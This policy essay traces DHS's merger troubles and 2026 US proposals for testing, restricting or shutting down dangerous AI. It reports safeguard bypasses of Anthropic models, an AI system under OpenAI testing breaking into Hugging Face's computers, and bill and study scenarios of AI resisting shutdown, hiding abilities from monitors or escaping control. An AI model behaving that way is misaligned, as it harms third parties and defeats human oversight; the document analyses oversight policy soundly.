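The inspector general found that nine of the ten temporary officers DHS had sent to review visa applications in Saudi Arabia could not read or speak Arabic. Border officers were using a database inherited from the INS that recorded two fingerprints per person, while the FBI's recorded ten. Two years after the merger, the databases were still not fully connected. The merger had not put them under one secretary, because the FBI had stayed in the Justice Department.

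The merger did not immediately fix some weaknesses that were older than the department. In 2002 reporters from ABC News hid depleted uranium, a weakly radioactive metal, in a shipping container and got it past the Customs Service. In 2003, after the new border bureau had been part of DHS for six months, the reporters got depleted uranium past it too. Officials had marked both shipments as high-risk, and inspectors examined the second one before letting it leave the port. DHS later brought in more sensitive detectors and better training.

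In an outside assessment in March 2004, Donald Kettl, a specialist in public administration, gave DHS a C+ overall. Aviation security and intelligence each got a B−, and coordination with state and local governments got the lowest grade, a C. Kettl thought the areas that most needed improvement involved coordination, the problem the department was meant to solve.

By 2019 DHS had met three of GAO's five criteria for leaving the High-Risk List, according to HSToday's *Important Progress Made, But More Work Needed to Strengthen DHS Management*. In 2023 GAO narrowed the listing to information technology and financial management, which suggests it no longer considered the merger as a whole to be at risk.

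The remaining problems have been hard to fix. DHS tried to build one financial system for the whole department, failed, and in fiscal year 2014 switched to modernizing each component's system separately. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard's new system reached full operation only in August 2025. FEMA's new system will cost an estimated $853 million, and GAO judged its schedule unreliable. The program for ICE did not yet have a cost estimate.

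DHS had similar problems with personnel software. It spent at least $262 million on it between 2005 and 2023 and missed 12 of the 15 goals it had set in 2011, according to a GAO summary in OrangeSlices AI's *GAO: Homeland Security*. The White House had promised in 2002 that eliminating duplication would eventually save money. Those savings depended on common systems, which the department did not produce in these two areas despite years of work and heavy spending.

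### Low morale and too many committees

In the federal employee survey that Light cited in 2007, DHS ranked last of 36 agencies for job satisfaction, management and leadership. Nearly 100,000 civil servants left the department in its first four years, during which it had two secretaries, three deputy secretaries and four heads of the TSA.

The merger is only part of the explanation. Many of those who left were airport screeners looking for better pay, and screeners and other TSA staff made up about a quarter of the department. The agencies had also varied in quality before the merger. Government Executive's reporters had rated the Coast Guard and FEMA highly, the Customs Service as average at best, and the INS worst of all. A department that included the old INS would probably have scored poorly in any survey. But the merger also gave employees new reasons to complain, including the long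 fight over their union rights and an order to put terrorism first when many had joined to do something else.

The Homeland Security Act urged both chambers of Congress to review their committees to match the new department. The House created a homeland security committee that was temporary at first but had formal oversight powers by 2005. The older committees still claimed oversight of the department, and in 2006 its officials had to testify before 70 committees and subcommittees, according to Light.

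Divided congressional oversight took up managers' time and left no committee responsible for weighing one part of the department against another. Congress also added to the workload by demanding reports. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said in 2005 that DHS had missed more than 125 deadlines set by Congress. One advantage of the older committees was that their members knew the agencies' other duties and could defend them, as senators had done for the Coast Guard in 2002. But Congress had insisted on moving the agencies while largely exempting itself from the reorganization.

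### The 2005 review

Michael Chertoff succeeded Ridge in early 2005, announced a review of the department on 16 March and presented the results in July. He removed a layer of management so that the TSA, CBP, ICE and other operating agencies would report directly to him. He also created the policy and intelligence posts that the White House drafters had left out, along with a chief medical officer and an assistant secretary for cybersecurity. Under the changes, foreign visitors would have to give ten fingerprints instead of two.

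Democrats on the House committee welcomed many of these changes. But in *Protecting America Against Terrorists*, Thompson, Lofgren and colleagues complained that the department had asked committee members for their views less than 24 hours before the announcement. They also warned that a less able secretary might struggle with so many agencies reporting to him. Bombers had just attacked London's transport system, and the Democrats objected that the review did little about the TSA's neglect of railways and buses.

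Chertoff also split FEMA's work. A new directorate would help states and cities prepare for disasters, while FEMA would concentrate on responding to them. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that preparedness and response were closely linked, and that policy in both areas could suffer if the two offices did not work well together.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Before the merger, FEMA was an independent agency whose director reported to the president. Inside DHS it became part of a larger division, and its head, Michael Brown, reported to the secretary. For three years officials cut its natural disaster budget to free money for counterterrorism, and dozens of experienced senior managers left.

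Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, killing more than a thousand people and flooding New Orleans for weeks. FEMA was slow to send help, and Light says the White House ignored the obvious need to act. He attributes the failure partly to inexperienced political appointees. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, had previously been a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association. Light also blames the budget cuts, the loss of senior staff and FEMA's low position in the department.

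He claimed that Chertoff's review had stripped FEMA of its preparedness duties just before the storm. Chertoff announced that change in July, but it was not due to take effect until October. The announcement could have distracted FEMA's managers and damaged morale, but it cannot have been a main cause of the poor response. FEMA's earlier loss of money and people is a better explanation.

Official investigators did not mainly blame the merger. In early 2006 a House committee found failures at every level of government, including the city and the state. It noted that emergency managers had warned for years that FEMA was growing weaker, and that many blamed the loss of experienced staff and the separation of preparedness from response. A Senate committee went further and recommended that a stronger agency replace FEMA but stay inside DHS. The senators evidently thought the department had managed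 FEMA badly, and that better rules could prevent this without reversing the merger.

FEMA's earlier history supports some of their caution. The agency was independent when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, and its response was also slow and widely criticized. It improved greatly in the following years while remaining independent, so leadership clearly mattered. The president would also have chosen the head of an independent FEMA in 2005, and nothing suggests he would have chosen someone more experienced. The merger more plausibly explains the cuts, because it let a secretary whose main job was preventing terrorism divide resources between FEMA and the department's other components. Even so, an independent FEMA might also have lost money to counterterrorism after September 2001.

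In October 2006 Congress passed a law that returned preparedness to FEMA and required its head to have experience in emergency management. The head could again advise the president directly. The secretary could no longer substantially reduce FEMA's duties, a protection similar to the one the Coast Guard had received in 2002. FEMA stayed in the department, and the law did not settle how FEMA should divide its money. Light reported the next year that three-quarters of FEMA's budget still went to terrorism.

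### How the cyber office became CISA

DHS also placed computer security too low in the organization. In June 2003 it created a National Cyber Security Division, whose head would also serve as the president's chief adviser on the subject. Until then, the chief adviser had worked on the National Security Council staff at the White House. The new post was at least three levels below Ridge. Richard Clarke, who had held the White House job, said the new one was "not a senior enough position."

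Chertoff's review raised the post to assistant secretary. In November 2018 Congress turned the directorate that handled this work into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with its own director and the same standing as the department's other operating agencies. The law mostly changed the organization's name and status. CISA could now recruit staff and deal with companies under a name that described its job, but it still relied mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation. It also still depended on other parts of DHS for some basic services, such as financial management, which ICE was providing in 2026.

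The department therefore took 15 years to give cybersecurity the rank that Clarke and others had wanted at the start. The fixes to FEMA and to the policy and intelligence offices came sooner, but they too restored or added things that people outside the drafting group could have said were needed in 2002.

### Whether merging was the right approach

The sociologist Charles Perrow thinks central control was the wrong way to organize such varied work. He argues that a small agency with similar tasks can be run by orders from the top, but a very large one with diverse tasks needs to leave decisions to its parts, make its aims clear to them and make sure they share information. He would have kept the agencies where they were and given Ridge's White House office the president's full support. For example, Ridge could have demanded that the FBI and CIA exchange staff, and checked that they did. President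 Clinton's administration had ordered such exchanges, but they did not happen because nobody checked.

Clarke similarly predicted that reorganizing would make the country less able to deal with domestic security "for years to come," because even the smaller mergers that created the Energy and Transportation Departments had taken years to settle.

The early record supports Clarke's forecast, but Perrow's alternative depends heavily on the president. Perrow says it would have needed exceptional activism from the White House and thinks Bush gave the subject too little attention. Bush had already let his cabinet defeat Ridge's modest plan for the border agencies. A coordinator's influence can also disappear when the president loses interest or leaves office, whereas a department keeps its powers and budget. Perrow argues convincingly that coordination could have worked under a committed president,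 but less convincingly that it would have worked under Bush.

Light's criticism is narrower. He accepts that a new department can be useful but thinks this one included agencies with too little in common. In 2007 he proposed returning the Secret Service and the guards of federal buildings to their former departments, and merging CBP with ICE, which had been quarreling over money and responsibilities since 2003. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had also recommended that merger. Light still thought it was too early to call the department a failure.

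Defenders of the merger have their best evidence at the border. CBP put customs and immigration inspectors, who used to run neighboring lanes separately, under one command, and Light himself credits DHS with notable gains in border security. This supports merging the border agencies, as Ridge first proposed, but it is much weaker evidence for including FEMA or the Secret Service. DHS also created a new division in border work by splitting it between CBP and ICE.

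The other main defense is that mergers take time. GAO estimated that even simpler ones needed five to seven years, and Chertoff reminded Congress that the Defense Department had taken 40 years to come together. GAO's estimate makes the department's early troubles look less damning, but by that standard the merger should have been largely complete by 2010. The comparison with the Defense Department is also less reassuring than Chertoff intended, because the armed services needed more than time. In 1986 Congress had to pass a law that strengthened joint commanders, partly because the services still worked badly together.

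### The department in 2026

DHS has an annual budget of about $60 billion, not counting extra disaster funding, according to Currie's (2025) GAO testimony to Congress, *Department of Homeland Security*. In February 2025, GAO added federal disaster assistance to its High-Risk List, making it the department's second area on the list. In July 2026, GAO had 39 priority recommendations for DHS, according to HSToday's *GAO: DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations*.

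Headquarters spent two decades trying to gain control over what the department's components bought, but some of its management controls have weakened recently. DHS plans to spend at least $55 billion on programs to develop and buy ships, computer systems and other equipment. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) found that in October 2025 the department dissolved a key office overseeing such purchases, and that some programs had lost as much as 20 percent of their staff.

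Members of Congress have proposed several ways to break up the department.

| Proposal | What would leave DHS | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA Act | FEMA | Independent agency |
| Moskowitz package | FEMA, TSA, Secret Service | Independent agency, Transportation Department, Executive Office of the President |
| Reimagining Safety Act | Every component, since it would abolish the department | TSA and Coast Guard to the Transportation Department; a new community safety department |

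The FEMA Act has the broadest support. It would make FEMA a cabinet-level agency with its own inspector general. Its sponsors, who released a draft in May 2025, argued that FEMA should report directly to the president because disaster law already gives him the main powers (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats, 2025). The House transportation committee approved the bill 57 to 3 that September (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan FEMA Bill Moves in House as Workforce Woes Grow*, 2025). The vote took place there rather than in the homeland security committee, which shows how firmly the older committees have kept their claims to jurisdiction. Supporters were still testifying for the bill in July 2026, saying it would make aid easier to get (Newhouse, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*, 2026).

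Independence would protect FEMA's budget from a secretary with other priorities and give the agency more direct access to the president. It would do less about the problem GAO stressed in 2025, that more than 30 federal bodies share responsibility for disaster recovery, because most of them are already outside DHS.

Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who once ran his state's emergency management agency, introduced a wider package in the spring of 2026, with a Republican partner on each bill. In *Moskowitz Unveils Bipartisan Legislative Package to Reform the Department of Homeland Security*, his office says DHS has become too big and too exposed to political fights. He argues for moving the TSA because screeners go unpaid when Congress cannot agree on the DHS budget, often because of disputes unrelated to airports. Moving them would help in a lapse that affected only DHS, like the one that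 spring, but not if the Transportation Department's funding lapsed too.

Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, wants to abolish the department. In June 2026 she described a plan to turn its main components into separate, more independent bodies (DiMolfetta 2026, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*). She introduced the Reimagining Safety Act on 13 October (Erikson 2026, *Ramirez Introduces the Reimagining Safety Act, Legislation to Dismantle DHS, Abolish ICE*). The bill would also abolish ICE and CBP, and Ramirez says it would put $150 billion into communities (Stapleton 2026, *Legislation proposed to dismantle DHS, divert funding*). The chairman of the Illinois Republican Party called it disturbing that she had announced the bill so soon after the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

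Her main complaint, in Common Dreams' *After Raid of Omar’s Home and Latest ICE Shooting, Ramirez Unveils Bill* (2026), is that the government has used DHS since the beginning to "target and persecute those they consider the public enemy." The bill would also stop the government from putting people on a no-fly list without a warrant or a criminal conviction, according to RootsAction's *Replace So-Called Homeland Security with Department of Community Safety* (2026). That limit would address her complaint more directly than moving offices to other departments, because those departments could use the same powers in the same way. And if breaking up CBP put customs and immigration inspectors back in separate agencies, the country would lose the merger's clearest benefit.

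Any of these bills that does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

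## US powers over dangerous AI and the bills to extend them

In late 2026 no federal official had clear legal power to make a company shut down a dangerous AI system. The government could test new models when their developers agreed, and it could restrict exports. Members of Congress had proposed bills to give stronger powers to DHS, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Energy and Commerce Departments, but none appears to have become law by early December.

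### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department tests AI models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department founded the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, according to FedScoop. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, agreed to give the center access to major new models before and after release. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes how, in November 2024, the center's testers used publicly available tricks to make an Anthropic model answer requests it should have refused. The testers could publish the result, but the agreement was voluntary and gave them no power to delay a release.

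Congress has not established CAISI in law, so its staff and budget depend on the commerce secretary and on yearly appropriations, and a secretary could presumably close it without asking Congress. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 through 2029. The draft would also give the center special powers over hiring and pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the draft.

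On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity agency inside DHS) to develop a classified method for measuring how well these models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Developers may submit a model for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so developers can release a model without the review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

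CISA has no power over AI developers, and the Trump administration has cut the agency's funding significantly, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). In September, Gottheimer introduced a bill that would authorize $100 million for CISA from 2027 to 2031. CISA would use the money to give operators of water plants and other critical infrastructure free use of AI models to find weaknesses in their systems.

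The binding rules for AI developers have come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing risk and to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois passed a law in July that also requires outside audits. These laws force companies to disclose more, but they give the federal government no way to stop a system.

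### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to let any foreign national use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

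On 26 June the department let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Mills describes these as the first export controls the United States had applied directly to an AI model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mills also sees the episode as evidence that officials will restrict a model and then back down quickly once they have negotiated safeguards.

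The government had taken a commercial AI model offline without a new law, but only because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. A company that could might have obeyed the same order while still serving every American. Export law controls who receives a technology, so it is poorly suited to a system that goes wrong in the United States while its developer is running it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

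### A shutdown power for DHS

On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give DHS that power explicitly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act. It would apply to systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

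The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system, or someone else, interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
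- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

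Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the problem with Anthropic's models and the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The bill's text makes both claims doubtful. In June, Commerce acted on a weakness that researchers had found, but under the bill DHS could issue an order only after an incident. Unless officials could show that Fable had already caused an incident, the export law that Lieu found awkward would have been more useful than his bill.

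The breach came closer to what the bill describes, but an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI said that its system had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the company could claim the exemption. DHS could reply that an attack on someone else's computers is no longer part of a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Another difficulty is that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. DHS could widen the definition of covered systems by rule each year, but it could not change the definition of an incident. Congress could easily fix that definition by limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test.

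The schedule would also be hard to meet. DHS would have 90 days to write the main rules. ATSA let the TSA skip notice and comment in emergencies, but the bill gives DHS no such exemption. (The FAA never finished its certification rule.) CISA would have to audit companies, inspect their sites and verify shutdowns, but the bill provides no money for this work. CISA is also part of a department that has been on GAO's High-Risk List since 2003.

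### Testing before release

Other bills would require models to be examined before public release. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to Mills, developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so it could assess whether they would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA is a natural choice for the cyber tests because it specializes in breaking into foreign networks and protecting American ones, but it is a less obvious choice for biology. It might also be tempted to keep a model's most useful hacking abilities for its own work instead of having the developer remove them.

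A September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory AI testing program. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

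Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, turned one part of their June draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), under which licensed private assessors would review the largest developers.

| Proposal | Host | Who examines the system | Main means of control | Deadline or money | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, through CISA | CISA, after an incident | Order to slow or shut down | Rules in 90 days; no funding | Introduced July 2026 |
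| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA | Access before release | Review must come before release | Introduced September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department | Mandatory testing, daily fines | Program in 90 days | Introduced September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Private verifiers; CAISI also evaluates models | Audits and disclosure | $100 million a year for CAISI | Draft; one part introduced as the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |

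The choice between government and private testers depends partly on how many companies need testing. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release, with private assessors doing some of the work. Critiquing this plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. A lack of money could weaken the American AI Security Act or the Energy Department's program differently, because a short-staffed agency would either delay releases or approve models with little scrutiny.

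Several proposals are mainly about collecting information. A House bill of June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants better tracking of AI incidents. In November, after a series of technology outages, DiMolfetta reported on a bill that would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Review boards usually investigate after the event and recommend changes. Such a board could give Congress reliable facts about a breach, but officials would need another power to stop a system while it was causing harm.

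Few of these sponsors want a new agency. One who does is Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has gone further than any of them and reportedly planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic has also tried to shape the law. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. He meant technical testing of the models. The FAA also supervised airport checkpoints before 2001, and its record there was much worse.

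On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would let outside evaluators work without a license and would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

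The court requirement would protect companies from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. But it would also put the burden on the government when it might have only a few days of test results and the company would have most of the information. Lieu's bill instead puts the burden on the company, which must obey first and go to court afterwards.

In November, Amodei called for stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Power over training would reach further than most of the bills, which concentrate on release or what happens afterwards. It would also have been more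 relevant to the Hugging Face breach, because a developer can lose control of a model it has not released. But his outline commits Anthropic to less than a draft bill would, and it omits details likely to cause legal disputes.

### Congress after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. The published text is stamped 13 July, so they had evidently begun work on it before the disclosure. Legislators in 2001 also acted quickly partly by using proposals they already had.

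On 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass his bill that year. Later that month Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September Gottheimer and Lawler proposed giving the government a year to write security standards for AI agents, systems that can act on their own. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

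Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 19 November, 121 days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members launched an AI safety caucus with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus can arrange briefings and build support but cannot send a bill to the floor.

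ATSA became law 69 days after the attacks. By 28 September, 69 days after OpenAI's disclosure, there were several new bills but no new law. On 5 December, 137 days after the disclosure, pending bills had about a month left before they would lapse.

The most obvious reason for the difference is that the hijackers killed thousands of people, while the breach harmed a company most Americans had probably never heard of. The president's position also mattered. Bush wanted an aviation security law and mainly disputed who should employ the screeners, while the White House in 2026 opposed mandatory rules altogether. Congress had also not agreed on which department should be in charge, who should do the testing or what should happen to state laws. Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but answering a poll takes little effort and puts much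 less pressure on Congress than refusing to fly.

### The case against new powers

The Trump administration has begun to act on AI's security risks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. They had dismissed the risks for months, but by the end of June they had set up a review program and imposed export controls. They still oppose binding rules, arguing that these would hold back American companies. In September US officials urged other members of the G20, a group of large economies, to avoid security rules that could hurt profits or force changes to products.

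David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term here means that a large company wants rules it can afford but its smaller rivals cannot. The worry has a real basis. If testing, reports and lawyers cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 percent of revenue at a company earning $500 million but only 0.2 percent at one earning $10 billion.

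The proposals only partly fit Sacks's charge. Lieu's bill exempts companies whose covered systems earn them less than $500 million, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies only to systems trained with enormous computing power. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic along with everyone else. It would help slower companies catch up if it applied only to the most advanced models, but it could preserve the leaders' advantage if every company had to wait equally long after each large improvement. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against the waiting period, though Amodei has not settled its details.

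Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak. Airlines did this before 2001, when they resisted a duty to detect weapons and pressed for cheap screening. The leaked October bill better supports this version of the charge, since Anthropic had written a high legal barrier to government action into a law that would govern it. Anthropic also seems to have considerable influence. According to unnamed sources in a headline carried by Newsquawk, *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing an AI bill that autumn when disagreements with the company put it on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or stronger bill.

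Some opponents of the House draft want more regulation. The draft would override state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock considers it the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Congress could meet Bullock's objection by overriding only the state rules that the federal law replaced, but companies would then still have to follow different rules in different states.

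## Setting up an AI security agency after an attack

If an AI attack killed many people, Congress would probably write a law within weeks from whatever proposals it had, as it did in 2001. The law might create a federal AI security agency with legal power to test, restrict or stop AI systems. Any lessons from the TSA and DHS about how to set one up are inferences, because they are only two cases and neither had to regulate a technology that changes every few months.

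### Using existing powers first

The government grounded aircraft and banned small knives in September 2001 without a new law. After an AI attack, officials could ask the developer to shut its system down, order it to do so under an existing law, or wait for Congress to pass a new one. Asking is quickest, but the developer can refuse. An order is binding only to the extent that existing law authorizes it.

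The export order of June 2026 is the closest precedent. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls using them on AI models unprecedented, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether the June letter fits the department's rules on what counts as releasing a technology.

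The government also held back OpenAI's latest model that month, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) in *The Next Mythos Moments*. They warn that officials who improvise will either crack down too hard or find they have no suitable tool. Anthropic's Mythos was a fairly easy case, because software makers with early access could fix their code within weeks. Vaccines and protective equipment against an AI-designed pathogen would take far longer, and nobody can recall an open model once its developer has published the weights.

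Much of the work could be done before an attack. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign government's theft of a model's weights, and the use of a public model to make a biological weapon. In the first case, they propose that the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours. They also recommend written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, a hotline for worried employees of AI companies, and a clearer division of duties between agencies.

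Government lawyers could work out now which law, if any, allows each of those steps and who must sign the order, so that they don't have to do it during a crisis.

### Testing AI systems or supervising the testers

Congress spent much of autumn 2001 arguing over who should employ screeners, but the pilot program at five airports later suggested that the employer made little difference. The more basic flaw in the old system was that screening companies answered to the airlines. Similarly, who chooses AI testers, who pays them and who sees their results may matter more than whether they are civil servants.

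Government testers can use classified intelligence and have no customers to please. In the framework she released in October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, favored a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Private testers can pay staff more and may be able to expand faster. Blaine Dillingham's *Control Failure* describes private arrangements including licensed auditors, an industry body that regulates its own members, as in finance, and insurance premiums based on audits, as in nuclear power.

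Dillingham cares more about how often auditors test models, and he considers the twice-yearly audits the House draft would require far too infrequent. If a dangerous ability emerged at a random time between audits six months apart, auditors would find it three months later on average. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) estimates that the models companies used internally in early 2026 were about two months ahead of those they had released. So unless each release triggered its own review, the typical dangerous model would be public for about a month before an auditor saw it. Even a review before release would not have caught the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. Dillingham wants continuous monitoring inside the companies, and Wasil and colleagues suggest resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

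Leicht and Phillips-Robins think neither the government nor private assessors are ready for large-scale testing of models before release. A new agency would therefore probably need both its own testers and private ones. It could select and pay the private assessors, as the TSA does with screening companies at its contract airports, using money from a charge on developers. Its own staff could then repeat a random sample of the tests. If they kept finding flaws that the assessors had missed, the agency would know early that the assessors were too lenient or not good enough.

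### Choosing a host

Spencer Kelly (2024), in *Paths to an AI Agency*, studied 13 cases of agency creation, mainly the Environmental Protection Agency, DHS, CISA and the Space Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission. He found that larger agencies tend to be harder to create, however much support they have, and can cause confusion if their scope is unclear. Smaller ones usually have more specific duties. Most agencies combine existing units, and many follow a crisis, although a long political movement has often prepared the way.

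Kelly's study was a four-week course project, and the cases he highlights are all agencies that were created, so we can learn little from them about why other proposals failed. But CISA and DHS both fit his pattern. The TSA took its legal duties from the FAA but had to hire nearly all its staff, which cost far more than planned. That supports building an AI agency around an existing unit.

| Host | Main advantage | Main risk | Early sign of failure |
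|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through CAISI | Already tests models and works with developers | The department also promotes American industry | Officials delay or suppress unwelcome results |
| DHS, through CISA | Already handles cyberattacks with companies | AI would compete with borders and disasters for money | The secretary moves AI staff to other work |
| Energy Department | Has nuclear expertise and classified laboratories | Limited experience of regulating commercial software | Tests cover weapons and little else |
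| Independent commission | No department could overrule it | It would have to build its own support services | Seats on the commission stay empty |

Commerce is the easiest place to start, but there are already signs of trouble. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI had only about $10 million a year. Moving it to DHS or the Energy Department would not necessarily help, because the same president appoints all three secretaries. But Commerce has its own conflict of interest, because it would both promote and police the industry, as the FAA did before 2001.

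The campaign group ControlAI wants to take the testing center out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent regulator. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its paper, proposes commissioners from both parties who would serve staggered terms. The agency would license the training of the largest models, and a board of experts could order dangerous ones shut down. Fees from developers could fund the agency, but with only about five frontier developers, a $100 million budget would require about $20 million from each, and the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one closed. ControlAI accepts that Congress might reasonably leave the center in Commerce.

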